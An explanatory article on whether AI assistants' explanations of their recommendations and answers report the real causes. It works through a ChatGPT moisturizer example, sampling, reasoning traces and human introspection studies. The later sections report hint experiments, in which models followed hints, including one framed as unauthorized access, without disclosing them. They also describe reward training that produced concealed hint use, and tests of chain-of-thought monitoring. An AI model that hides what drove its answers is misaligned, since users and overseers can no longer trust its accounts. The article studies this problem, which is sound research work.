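# Faithfulness of AI-generated explanations of their own recommendations and answers

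## How an AI system produces an answer and an explanation of it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini often give reasons for their answers and product recommendations. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave a particular answer or recommendation. Researchers judge separately whether a self-explanation is plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes self-explanations as highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

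Older methods of explaining an automated decision work from outside the model. The tool LIME, for instance, marks the input words that influenced a prediction. Such tools require a lot of computation on models with hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A self-explanation only requires the model to generate some extra text, and anyone who can read the answer can read the explanation. Some of these readers are shoppers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count by Chatterji and colleagues in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

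### A moisturizer recommendation

In May 2026 a user told ChatGPT they wanted to buy a good face moisturizer, asked which was best, and requested a short answer. ChatGPT named CeraVe Moisturizing Cream as the safest "best overall" pick for most people, explaining in the same sentence that it is fragrance-free, recommended by dermatologists, hydrating, and suitable for sensitive skin. Below this were a source link and then a product card labeled "Best overall" with a rating of 4.8. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), a paper on how brands compete for such recommendations, opens with this exchange.

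Several things could have put CeraVe in that sentence. The brand may have appeared often and favourably in OpenAI's training text. OpenAI may have placed hidden instructions before the user's message, for example about tone or products to avoid. The choice may have come from a web page that ChatGPT's search had just fetched. If the model was given a list of products, CeraVe may have benefited from its position on the list, which accounted for 6.5% of the variation in rank in Chu and Hou's experiments. The user may have mentioned sensitive skin in an earlier chat. The choice may also have been due to chance, which affects the wording of most replies, in which case ChatGPT could name a rival brand next time.

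OpenAI's own account covers much of the same ground. In OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page, the company lists what ChatGPT considers when it selects products:

- the user's question, along with saved memories and custom instructions (standing directions that a user writes for all chats)
- product data such as price and description, and other content from third parties
- the response that the model generates before it considers any new search results
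- OpenAI's safety standards and product policies.

OpenAI does not say how much weight each factor carries, only that some will matter more than others depending on the request. A stated budget of $30, for example, shifts the focus to price. A user cannot tell from the list which factors determined the answer to the moisturizer question.

### From question to reply

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

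The picking usually involves chance. The model gives each candidate token a score s, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens, and the temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. Choosing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. As an invented example, suppose the opening tokens of three moisturizer brands score 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about one reply in three names a brand other than the top-scoring one. At T = 0.5, the top brand's probability rises to 87%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

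Because the model writes one token at a time, the reasons it writes after a recommendation cannot have influenced the name it had already written. In the moisturizer reply, for example, the model wrote "CeraVe" before "fragrance-free". The same considerations may still have influenced the choice earlier, in the calculation that gave CeraVe its score or in reasoning text that the user did not see.

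The scores depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are set during training. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word of existing passages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which "right", "around" or "back" could complete. Early guesses are largely random. The training program adjusts the weights a little at a time to give higher scores to the words that came next, and the predictions improve over a very large number of passages.

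A second stage, called post-training or fine-tuning, turns this text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the developer adjusts the weights to make the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. This training shapes the explanations as well as the answers. If people prefer recommendations with tidy reasons, the model will write tidy reasons more often. The people comparing replies can read the reasons but cannot see what produced the recommendation.

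Training leaves no record that anyone could consult afterwards. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the documents, only weights that have shifted slightly in response to them. A thousand skincare articles may have raised CeraVe's score, but the user cannot look up which ones. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) questioned six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with web search switched off, to isolate the brand names that come from training. They contrast the results with a shop shelf or a conventional recommender system, where a retailer or platform chooses from a known stock. A language model without search has no list of candidates for an outsider to inspect.

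An answer engine is a system that retrieves documents and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. In the process described in *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a retriever, which can be an ordinary search engine, first fetches documents likely to be relevant to the user's question. Software then combines the question and the documents into a prompt, with an instruction to answer from the documents. The model writes the answer, and the user sees it with links from its statements to the sources. Because the documents are part of the text that the model continues, a page published after the model was trained can affect the answer. The model's weights still influence the answer too, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues note that developers have had limited success in getting a model to write only from the documents in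 its prompt.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on a user's past chats, saved memories, files and connected email when it writes a reply, and may also use such details to word a search query. For example, a restaurant search may take account of the user's location or diet. Similarly, someone who once mentioned eczema might get different pages about moisturizers without typing the word again.

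### Why the same question gets different answers

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured how much recommendations vary when the question and the user stay the same. They put each of 117 product questions written by real people to the public ChatGPT site three times, in fresh logged-out sessions with no history. They compared the recommended products using Jaccard overlap, the number of products on both lists divided by the number of distinct products across the two. ChatGPT's mean overlap was 0.178. For two lists of five products, that falls between sharing one product (0.11) and sharing two (0.25). The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Mean overlap was 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with many search results. Despite this variation, ChatGPT labelled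 at least one product "best" in 73% of the replies that recommended any.

Sampling is one cause of the variation. Changes in the search results may be another, since a median of two and a half hours separated ChatGPT's repetitions. Lowering the temperature to zero would not remove all the variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reviews work by Renze and Guven, who found that outputs differed even at that setting and attributed the differences to floating-point arithmetic, batching and hardware. Computers round decimals, and the rounding can depend on how requests are grouped for processing. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on that choice. Outside testers often cannot lower the temperature. According to *Thinking*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company's newer models reject any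 request that changes it.

The wording of a question also affects the recommendations. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reports that rephrasing a shopping question changed the recommendations more than repeating it word for word did. Given this variation, a stated reason such as "recommended by dermatologists" might explain why CeraVe scores highly in general without explaining why it came up in one reply and another cream came up in the next.

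### Five things a user may take for an explanation

| What the user sees | What writes it | What information the writer has |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons within the answer | The language model, in the same run as the answer | The prompt, including any retrieved pages and user history, and the reply so far |
| Reasons given on request afterwards | A language model in a new run | The conversation; the earlier reasoning only under some settings |
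| A visible reasoning trace | The language model, before it answers; often a second model writes the summary on display | For the first model, the prompt; for the second, the trace |
| Citations | The language model or software around it | The retrieved pages and the answer |
| A fixed notice such as "because you viewed" | Ordinary software that fills in a template | Stored data, such as a log of viewed items |

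The reasons in the moisturizer reply belong in the first row. Herrewijnen and colleagues, drawing on an argument by Sarkar, claim that a model writes its reasons by the same process as its answer and without information about that process. This claim is empirical, and researchers have tested it in experiments. Adding "explain your choice" also changes the prompt, which can change the answer the user wanted explained.

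If the user had come back a minute later and typed "Why CeraVe?", the model would have started a new run with the transcript, including its own recommendation, as input. Any reasoning it wrote before the first reply might be missing. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to the company's API (the interface developers use to send requests), described a conversation in which the visible text carries over from turn to turn but the system discards the reasoning. OpenAI has since let developers carry earlier reasoning forward on models that support it. Anthropic keeps it by default on its newer models and removes it on older ones. If a developer switches a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the earlier reasoning is removed, and the explanation comes from a model that did not give the answer.

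A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. The model continues from this text when it writes the answer, so the trace can affect which brand it recommends, unlike an explanation written after the recommendation. Users rarely see the original trace. Anthropic never returns it. Instead, a different model writes a summary, which newer Claude models hide unless the developer asks for it. A request to write out the reasoning in the reply itself may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers an optional summary. In its guide's example, about the capital of France, the summary mentions adding "just a hint" of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence that doesn't include any. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on some current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra.

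Products differ in how precisely their citations link an answer to its sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that citations on the ChatGPT site refer to the reply as a whole, whereas Gemini links its sources to particular passages of the reply, which covered a median of 39% of its characters. Using OpenAI's API, which also lists the pages a search returned, they counted about 37 returned pages per question and about 3 cited in the final answer. Every cited page was among those returned. A user can't determine from these counts which pages affected the recommendation, and finding out whether a cited page did requires separate tests.

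Interface notices are the simplest of the five. When an online shop displays "because you viewed", a program looks up the viewing log and fills in a sentence that someone wrote in advance. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* reported that OpenAI added a similar feature to ChatGPT in May 2026, a button that lists the past chats or saved memories behind a personalized reply. OpenAI concedes that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

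The model generates some labels that look like fixed notices. According to OpenAI, "Budget-friendly" is one of these, and it may mean only that reviewers often mention good value. "Best price" has a firmer basis because it marks the lowest price that ChatGPT is aware of among the listed merchants. The "Best overall" label on the CeraVe card is probably generated by the model, in which case it repeats the recommendation and adds no independent support.

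All four reasons ChatGPT gave for recommending CeraVe may be true. But Chu and Hou point out that moisturizers share nearly identical active ingredients at similar concentrations. A true description of one cream can therefore fit others just as well. We can't tell from these reasons whether ChatGPT would have named something else if the cream had contained fragrance or if dermatologists had never recommended it.

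## What makes an explanation faithful

Testing whether ChatGPT's reasons for recommending CeraVe were faithful requires a more exact definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, but acknowledges that this leaves open what a reasoning process is and how two of them could be compared. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) redefines faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causes. This definition suits experiments better because a researcher can change a suspected cause and see whether the output changes.

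### Convincing, true, justified or useful

Suppose a shop's AI assistant always recommends the first cream on the list it receives and ignores the descriptions. It explains every choice by writing that the cream is gentle and that dermatologists recommend it. This explanation is plausible, because most shoppers would find it convincing, but it is not faithful, because neither reason affected the choice. "It was first on the list" would be faithful, but a shopper might not take it seriously.

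Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of unfaithful explanations with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, so a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case. They also rule out asking people to rate faithfulness, because such ratings measure plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

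An explanation's factual correctness depends on the cream, not on how the assistant chose it. The cream may well be gentle, in which case the assistant's explanation is true but unfaithful. Suppose that a different assistant does use the descriptions, and that a retailer has wrongly listed a scented cream as fragrance-free. If this assistant explains that it chose the cream for being fragrance-free, the explanation is faithful but false. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may likewise get a question wrong and faithfully report the reasoning behind its answer.

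A justification is a good reason for an answer, whether or not it helped produce the answer. If an assistant recommends a gentle cream to someone with eczema because of the cream's position in a list, its gentleness still justifies the recommendation, even though the list position, which is not a good reason, caused it. A buyer who just wants a decent cream may be satisfied with a justification, but a rival manufacturer who suspects unfair treatment needs to know the cause.

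An explanation can be useful to the reader without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided. A full record of the billions of calculations behind one reply would be faithful but useless to a shopper.

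Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by "actionability" as well, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of the model's reasoning. These positions are in tension, since an argument can be sound whether or not the model used it.

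### The assumptions behind the tests

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they look for signs that an explanation is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. Most of those tests were for older kinds of explanation, such as heat maps that colour the input words by importance, but researchers have also applied the assumptions to self-explanations.

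The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently cannot be faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose work Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, showed how to construct such cases by training a model to mimic another's predictions while yielding different explanations. The assumption also supports tests in which a person tries to predict a model's output from the input and an explanation. But it is hard to defend in full, because one program can multiply 6 by 7 through repeated addition while another gets the same answer by looking it up in a table.

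Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If a tester makes a trivial change to a cream's description and the recommendation stays the same, but the stated reason changes from "fragrance-free" to "good value", at least one of the explanations is suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests are better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because one bad case is enough to disprove it, while proving it would take a huge number of good ones.

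The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies erasure tests, in which the tester deletes the words that the explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change. Deleting the unimportant words should leave it alone. One measure built on this idea is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p(answer, given the full input) − p(answer, given the input without the cited words)

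If the probability of recommending CeraVe is 0.67 with the full description and 0.30 without "fragrance-free", comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.37. Sufficiency, a related measure, uses the probability of the answer when only the cited words remain. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the linearity assumption without endorsing it.

They also object to how researchers were using all three. Many papers found a counterexample and declared a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to have counterexamples, because an explanation approximates the process it describes, leaving out information, and so will diverge from it on some inputs. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want faithfulness judged by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for one group of similar inputs but not for others.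 For shopping advice, this would mean asking how often, and for which kinds of request, an assistant's stated reasons match the causes of its recommendations.

### Which objections defeat a test

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models. Some of their objections are stronger than others, and a tester can address some of them with more data.

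The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations from one run to the next, so a tester needs to run each version of the prompt many times and compare rates. Suppose an assistant names CeraVe in 60 runs out of 100, and in 20 out of 100 once the tester deletes "fragrance-free". The standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so a drop of 40 points is very unlikely to be chance. A drop from 60 to 55 would be inconclusive. Repeated sampling reveals a tendency but not the full cause of any one reply. If 40 runs in 100 name another cream, chance is part of why a given shopper got CeraVe, and assistants rarely mention chance when they explain their answers.

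Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite work by Bogaert and colleagues, who found that models with comparable performance can give substantially different explanations. More runs cannot resolve this problem. If models can reach the same predictions in different ways, a difference between two models' explanations doesn't show whether either explanation is faithful. Tests within a single model avoid this problem.

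Small changes in wording create another difficulty, since even removing a comma can change a model's output. If a tester deletes "fragrance-free" and the recommendation changes, the cause may be the word's meaning or simply the fact that the prompt was edited. Running the same two prompts a thousand times will not show which, because the edit may have the same effect every time. A test based on one edited prompt is therefore inadequate, but the method still works if the tester samples wordings as well as runs. The tester makes many edits that should not matter, measures how much they change the answer, and counts fragrance as a cause only if changing it changes the answer more.

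The most damaging objection to erasure tests is that models answer even when evidence is missing. They may go on labelling a review as positive or negative after a researcher has removed every word that expresses a feeling, and they answer questions whose answers cannot be worked out from the input. If a model's answer survives the removal of the words it credited, the model may still have relied on those words while they were there and fallen back on its training once they were gone. Repeating the test cannot distinguish this from never having relied on them, so an erasure test on its own cannot prove that a stated reason did nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that a surviving answer can count against an explanation, since the credited words were apparently not the basis for the answer, but that inference is too quick. Replacing "fragrance-free" with "scented" is more informative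 than deleting it, because the model then has contrary evidence in front of it.

Edited text causes other problems. A description with missing information can lead a model to refuse the task. If a language model wrote the altered version, the text may contain patterns that the model under test favours. Repeating the test doesn't help here either, because every run contains the same flaw, so the tester needs better edits.

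### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose an assistant will recommend any cream that is fragrance-free and also any cream that dermatologists endorse. CeraVe is both. Deleting one fact leaves the recommendation unchanged, and so does deleting the other, but deleting both changes it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a rule that struggles with this case. A researcher inserts a factor into the prompt and records two values. Influence, I, is 1 if the decision changes and 0 if it does not. Mention, M, is 1 if the self-explanation cites the factor and 0 otherwise. A faithful model mentions the factor if and only if it changed the decision, and a metric from Siegel and colleagues scores this over a whole dataset:

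Phi-CCT = Corr(I, M)

If the researcher adds the endorsement to a description that already contains "fragrance-free", nothing changes. I is 0, so a mention of dermatologists counts against the model, even though the endorsement alone would have been enough. "Because it is fragrance-free" is better described as a faithful but incomplete explanation. The researcher has to remove facts in combination to discover that, and the number of tests grows quickly, since ten facts can be present or absent in 1,024 ways.

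Faithfulness is also strained when a reason explains why an item is good but not why it was chosen over the others. A contrastive explanation names a difference between the chosen item and a rival that affected the choice. If all five creams on a shortlist are fragrance-free, that property may explain how CeraVe got onto the list, but it can't explain why CeraVe was chosen over the other four, which is what a user who asked for the best moisturizer wanted to know. A shopper who reads "fragrance-free" will probably suppose that the rivals contained fragrance. Jacovi and Goldberg trace failures of this kind to a mismatch between the causes in the model and the behaviour that people read into an explanation, and they develop contrastive explanations as a remedy. A tester can check a contrastive reason by swapping the property between the winner and the runner-up and seeing whether they change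 places.

Writing an explanation sometimes changes a model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking for an explanation can affect how accurately a model performs a task, and that even adding "Please answer this question" can lower performance. An explanation obtained this way may be faithful to the answer that came with it, but may not explain the answer the user would have got without asking for one. If prompts with and without the request lead to the same recommendations at the same rates over many runs, the explanation may apply to both, though the model could still be reaching those recommendations for different reasons.

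### What people do when asked for their reasons

An explanation can also be true but too general. "I picked it for its quality" may be accurate and still leave out what made the quality seem higher. Psychologists have argued about a case like this since *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) described an experiment with stockings.

In a study presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

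A companion experiment is even closer to brand recommendations. Eighty-one students memorized word pairs, including "ocean-moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

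Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their decisions by applying a general theory about what usually causes such a response, rather than by remembering how they decided. Sheerness, for example, sounds like a more likely reason to like stockings than their place on a table. On this account, people's explanations are plausible, but they are faithful only when the theory happens to fit the case. The best support comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which participants read a job application and rated the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant spilled coffee during the interview. Participants reported how each detail had influenced their ratings, and other people, who never saw the application, guessed what its effect would be. The participants' reports were about as accurate as the outsiders' guesses. For intelligence, the reports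 correlated with the true effects at 0.94 and the guesses at 0.98. For liking, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves noted that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other factors may have mattered more to them. The experiments also could not show that people are never accurate.

Nearly thirty years later, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) noted that the article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues' own contribution was choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome is not the one you chose. For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed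 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once and no more than 26% by any measure.

Most of them explained a choice they had not made. Raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so traces of the real choice can survive the swap. The experiment shows that people can construct reasons from whatever is in front of them, but not how often they do so when nobody has tricked them.

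### Later criticism of the stocking experiment

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop an objection that Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Suppose shoppers examine the stockings from left to right and prefer each new pair if it is no worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, they will choose the last one. Shoppers who cite "quality" would then be reporting their rule correctly, and position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

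The objection shows that the shoppers may have been honest, but moving a pair from the left end of the table to the right would still have improved its chances of being chosen. "Quality" does not explain why a shopper chose one pair over the identical pair beside it, so whether the answer is faithful depends on which question it is meant to answer. The favoured position also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments with pens, chairs, chewing gum and other items in which people favoured the middle.

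*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) finds a similar gap between levels in how people rate AI replies. In the data it analysed, 1,396 people stated what mattered to them and rated 29,347 replies. People who prioritised a quality such as factuality favoured models that others perceived as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on text measures meant to capture it. Length and formatting, which the survey never asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as those measures were. A person who says "I chose this reply because it was informative" may be describing a real impression without knowing that length helped to create it.

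The claim that outsiders can explain a person's choices as well as the person can has held up worst. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Across three studies, the average correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, though individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy did clearly worse. The setting favoured accurate reports, since the attributes were laid out and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), a study of how parents choose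 schools, the correlation between stated importance and the weights implied by choices averaged only 0.39. People seem to report considerations they deliberately weigh much more accurately than incidental influences such as the order of items on a table.

The human experiments suggest that a model, too, could give a fluent, specific and confident reason for a choice that had another cause. They do not show that language models produce explanations in the way people do. A model trained on human writing has presumably learned the same theories about why people like stockings or detergents, so it is reasonable to guess that it will fall back on them. But the success of Morris and colleagues' participants is no reason to think a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Only experiments on models can show whether they have such access.

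Nisbett and Wilson's experimental design also works for models. A tester can vary a factor, ask the model for its reasons, and compare them with an outsider's guess. The test can be cleaner with a model, because a tester can give it the same list in every possible order without it remembering the previous attempt. Shoppers would have remembered the four pairs of stockings, so Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from the choices of 52 different people.

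### Three senses that can be tested

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that researchers assess faithfulness through indirect measures that may capture different aspects of it, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Most of the tests address one of three properties: whether the explanation includes every important cause, whether the stated reasons caused the output, and whether the explanation predicts behaviour. An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an assistant discards every scented cream, recommends the first one left on the list and writes "because it is fragrance-free". The stated reason did affect the recommendation, but the explanation omits the effect of list order.

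To find omitted causes, a tester changes something the explanation does not mention. For example, if reordering the list of options changes the recommendation, then position is a cause the explanation left out, and the explanation is unfaithful.

To check whether the stated reason affected the recommendation, the tester changes the fact it refers to. Suppose an assistant says it recommended a cream because the cream is unscented. If the assistant stops recommending the cream when the description is changed to include "scented", the explanation passes. Tests of citation faithfulness similarly check whether the model relied on the document it cited.

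Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to judge explanations by whether they make an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed version of the input, called a counterfactual. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, measures how much the explanation improves these predictions. The invented assistant's explanation would help an observer predict what happens when a cream becomes scented, but not what happens when the list changes order, so its score depends on which counterfactuals the tester includes. A high score also does not guarantee that the explanation names the cause. "I prefer well-known brands" might help an observer predict an assistant's recommendations very well even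 if the real cause were how often each brand appeared in its training text.

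## Causes that explanations omit and stated reasons that do no work

In an omission test, a tester changes one thing in the input to find causes that the explanation leaves out. In a deletion test, the tester keeps the question the same but removes, shortens or reorders the written reasoning, then asks for the answer again. If the answer never changes, the reasoning may not have contributed to it.

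Researchers have mostly run these tests on reasoning traces and step-by-step answers, not on product recommendations. Traces ought to be faithful more easily, since the model writes them before the answer and can use them to reach it.

### Hints in exam questions

The omission test for reasoning traces goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin, Michael and colleagues. They added cues to the prompts of reasoning puzzles, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by giving worked examples in which the right option was always (A). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

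In April 2025 Anthropic applied the same design to two reasoning models, which are models trained to write a long trace before answering: its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others suggested misconduct. One told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left it to the model whether to use it. The score covers only the cases in which the model used the hint:

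mention rate = (hint-driven answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all hint-driven answers)

Averaged over all hint types, Claude's mention rate was 25% and R1's was 39%. For the group that included the unauthorized-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity does not explain the omissions.

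Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. It hoped that a model that relied more on its trace would also put more into it. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in under 2% of traces. In Anthropic's example, a medical question about which of four things increases cancer risk comes with a hint that wrongly points to fish, and the trace argues at length for that answer.

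Anthropic describes these scenarios as somewhat contrived, and a model can answer a multiple-choice question by copying a hint, without reasoning at all. Anthropic's summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, limits its warning to similar settings, where the model can do the task without a reasoning trace.

### Repetitions on newer models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, although the two experiments used different prompts, versions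 of R1 and ways of counting mentions.

Averaged over the 12 models, the mention rate varied widely by type of hint: 79.4% for hints about unauthorized access, 53.9% for opinions voiced by the user, and 35.5% for earlier answers attributed to the model itself. Chat assistant users often supply the last two types without meaning to, for example by writing "I've heard CeraVe is the best."

A trace may also mention a hint that the visible answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. Only the trace referred to the hint in 55.4% of these cases, and neither text did in another 11.8%. A user who saw only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

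Whether the task requires reasoning also matters. Emmons and colleagues ran an experiment on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot and Hao (2026) extended it to 11 models from six families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*. They used questions that each model could usually answer correctly, and compared simple hints, which state the wrong answer, with hints that the model has to decode. One coded hint numbers the options from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is the 24th letter, so it equals 23, and D equals 3. Their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to option C.

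All 11 models chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it than with no hint, even counting only responses that did not mention the hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 result is hard to reconcile with the claim that hint tests become uninformative for stronger models, but OpenAI withholds raw traces, so the testers may have read a summary that left out a mention of the hint. For coded hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed one usually wrote out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao caution that their experiment cannot distinguish a model that is unable to decode a hint silently from one that is less inclined to follow it.

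How often a model follows a hint is a separate measure from how often it fails to disclose having done so. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle of the range for nondisclosure. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of nondisclosure but was only moderately prone to following simple hints. The likely hidden influences on a product recommendation, such as a brand's fame or its place in a list, resemble simple hints because they can affect a model without it writing out any reasoning.

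### What counts as a mention

Calculating a mention rate requires classifying each trace by whether it mentions the hint, and with thousands of traces a program usually does this. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three such classifiers over the same 10,276 traces from the 12-model experiment. The first searched for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found a mention in 74.4% of traces. The second used the same patterns, then passed the traces that matched none of them to a panel of three language models, which voted. This raised the rate to 82.6%. The third was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and it gave a rate of 69.7%.

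| Kind of hint | Word patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 |
| An earlier answer attributed to the model | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 |
| Metadata containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 |

The disagreement over users' opinions runs almost entirely in one direction. Of 2,034 such traces, 883 passed with the panel and failed with Claude Sonnet 4, while only 2 did the reverse. Young measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two classifiers would produce by chance:

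κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two classifiers gave the same verdict on 56.5% of these traces. But since one passed nearly everything and the other about half, they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The numbers come from two standards, one that counts any mention of a factor and a stricter one that counts only factors given as reasons. A trace that contains "the user thinks it's A" and then builds an independent case for A meets only the first. The stricter standard is closer to faithfulness, because an explanation that mentions a factor only in passing hasn't reported it as a cause. But we can't tell whether Claude Sonnet 4 applied the stricter standard correctly, because Young had no set of verdicts known to be right to compare its verdicts with.

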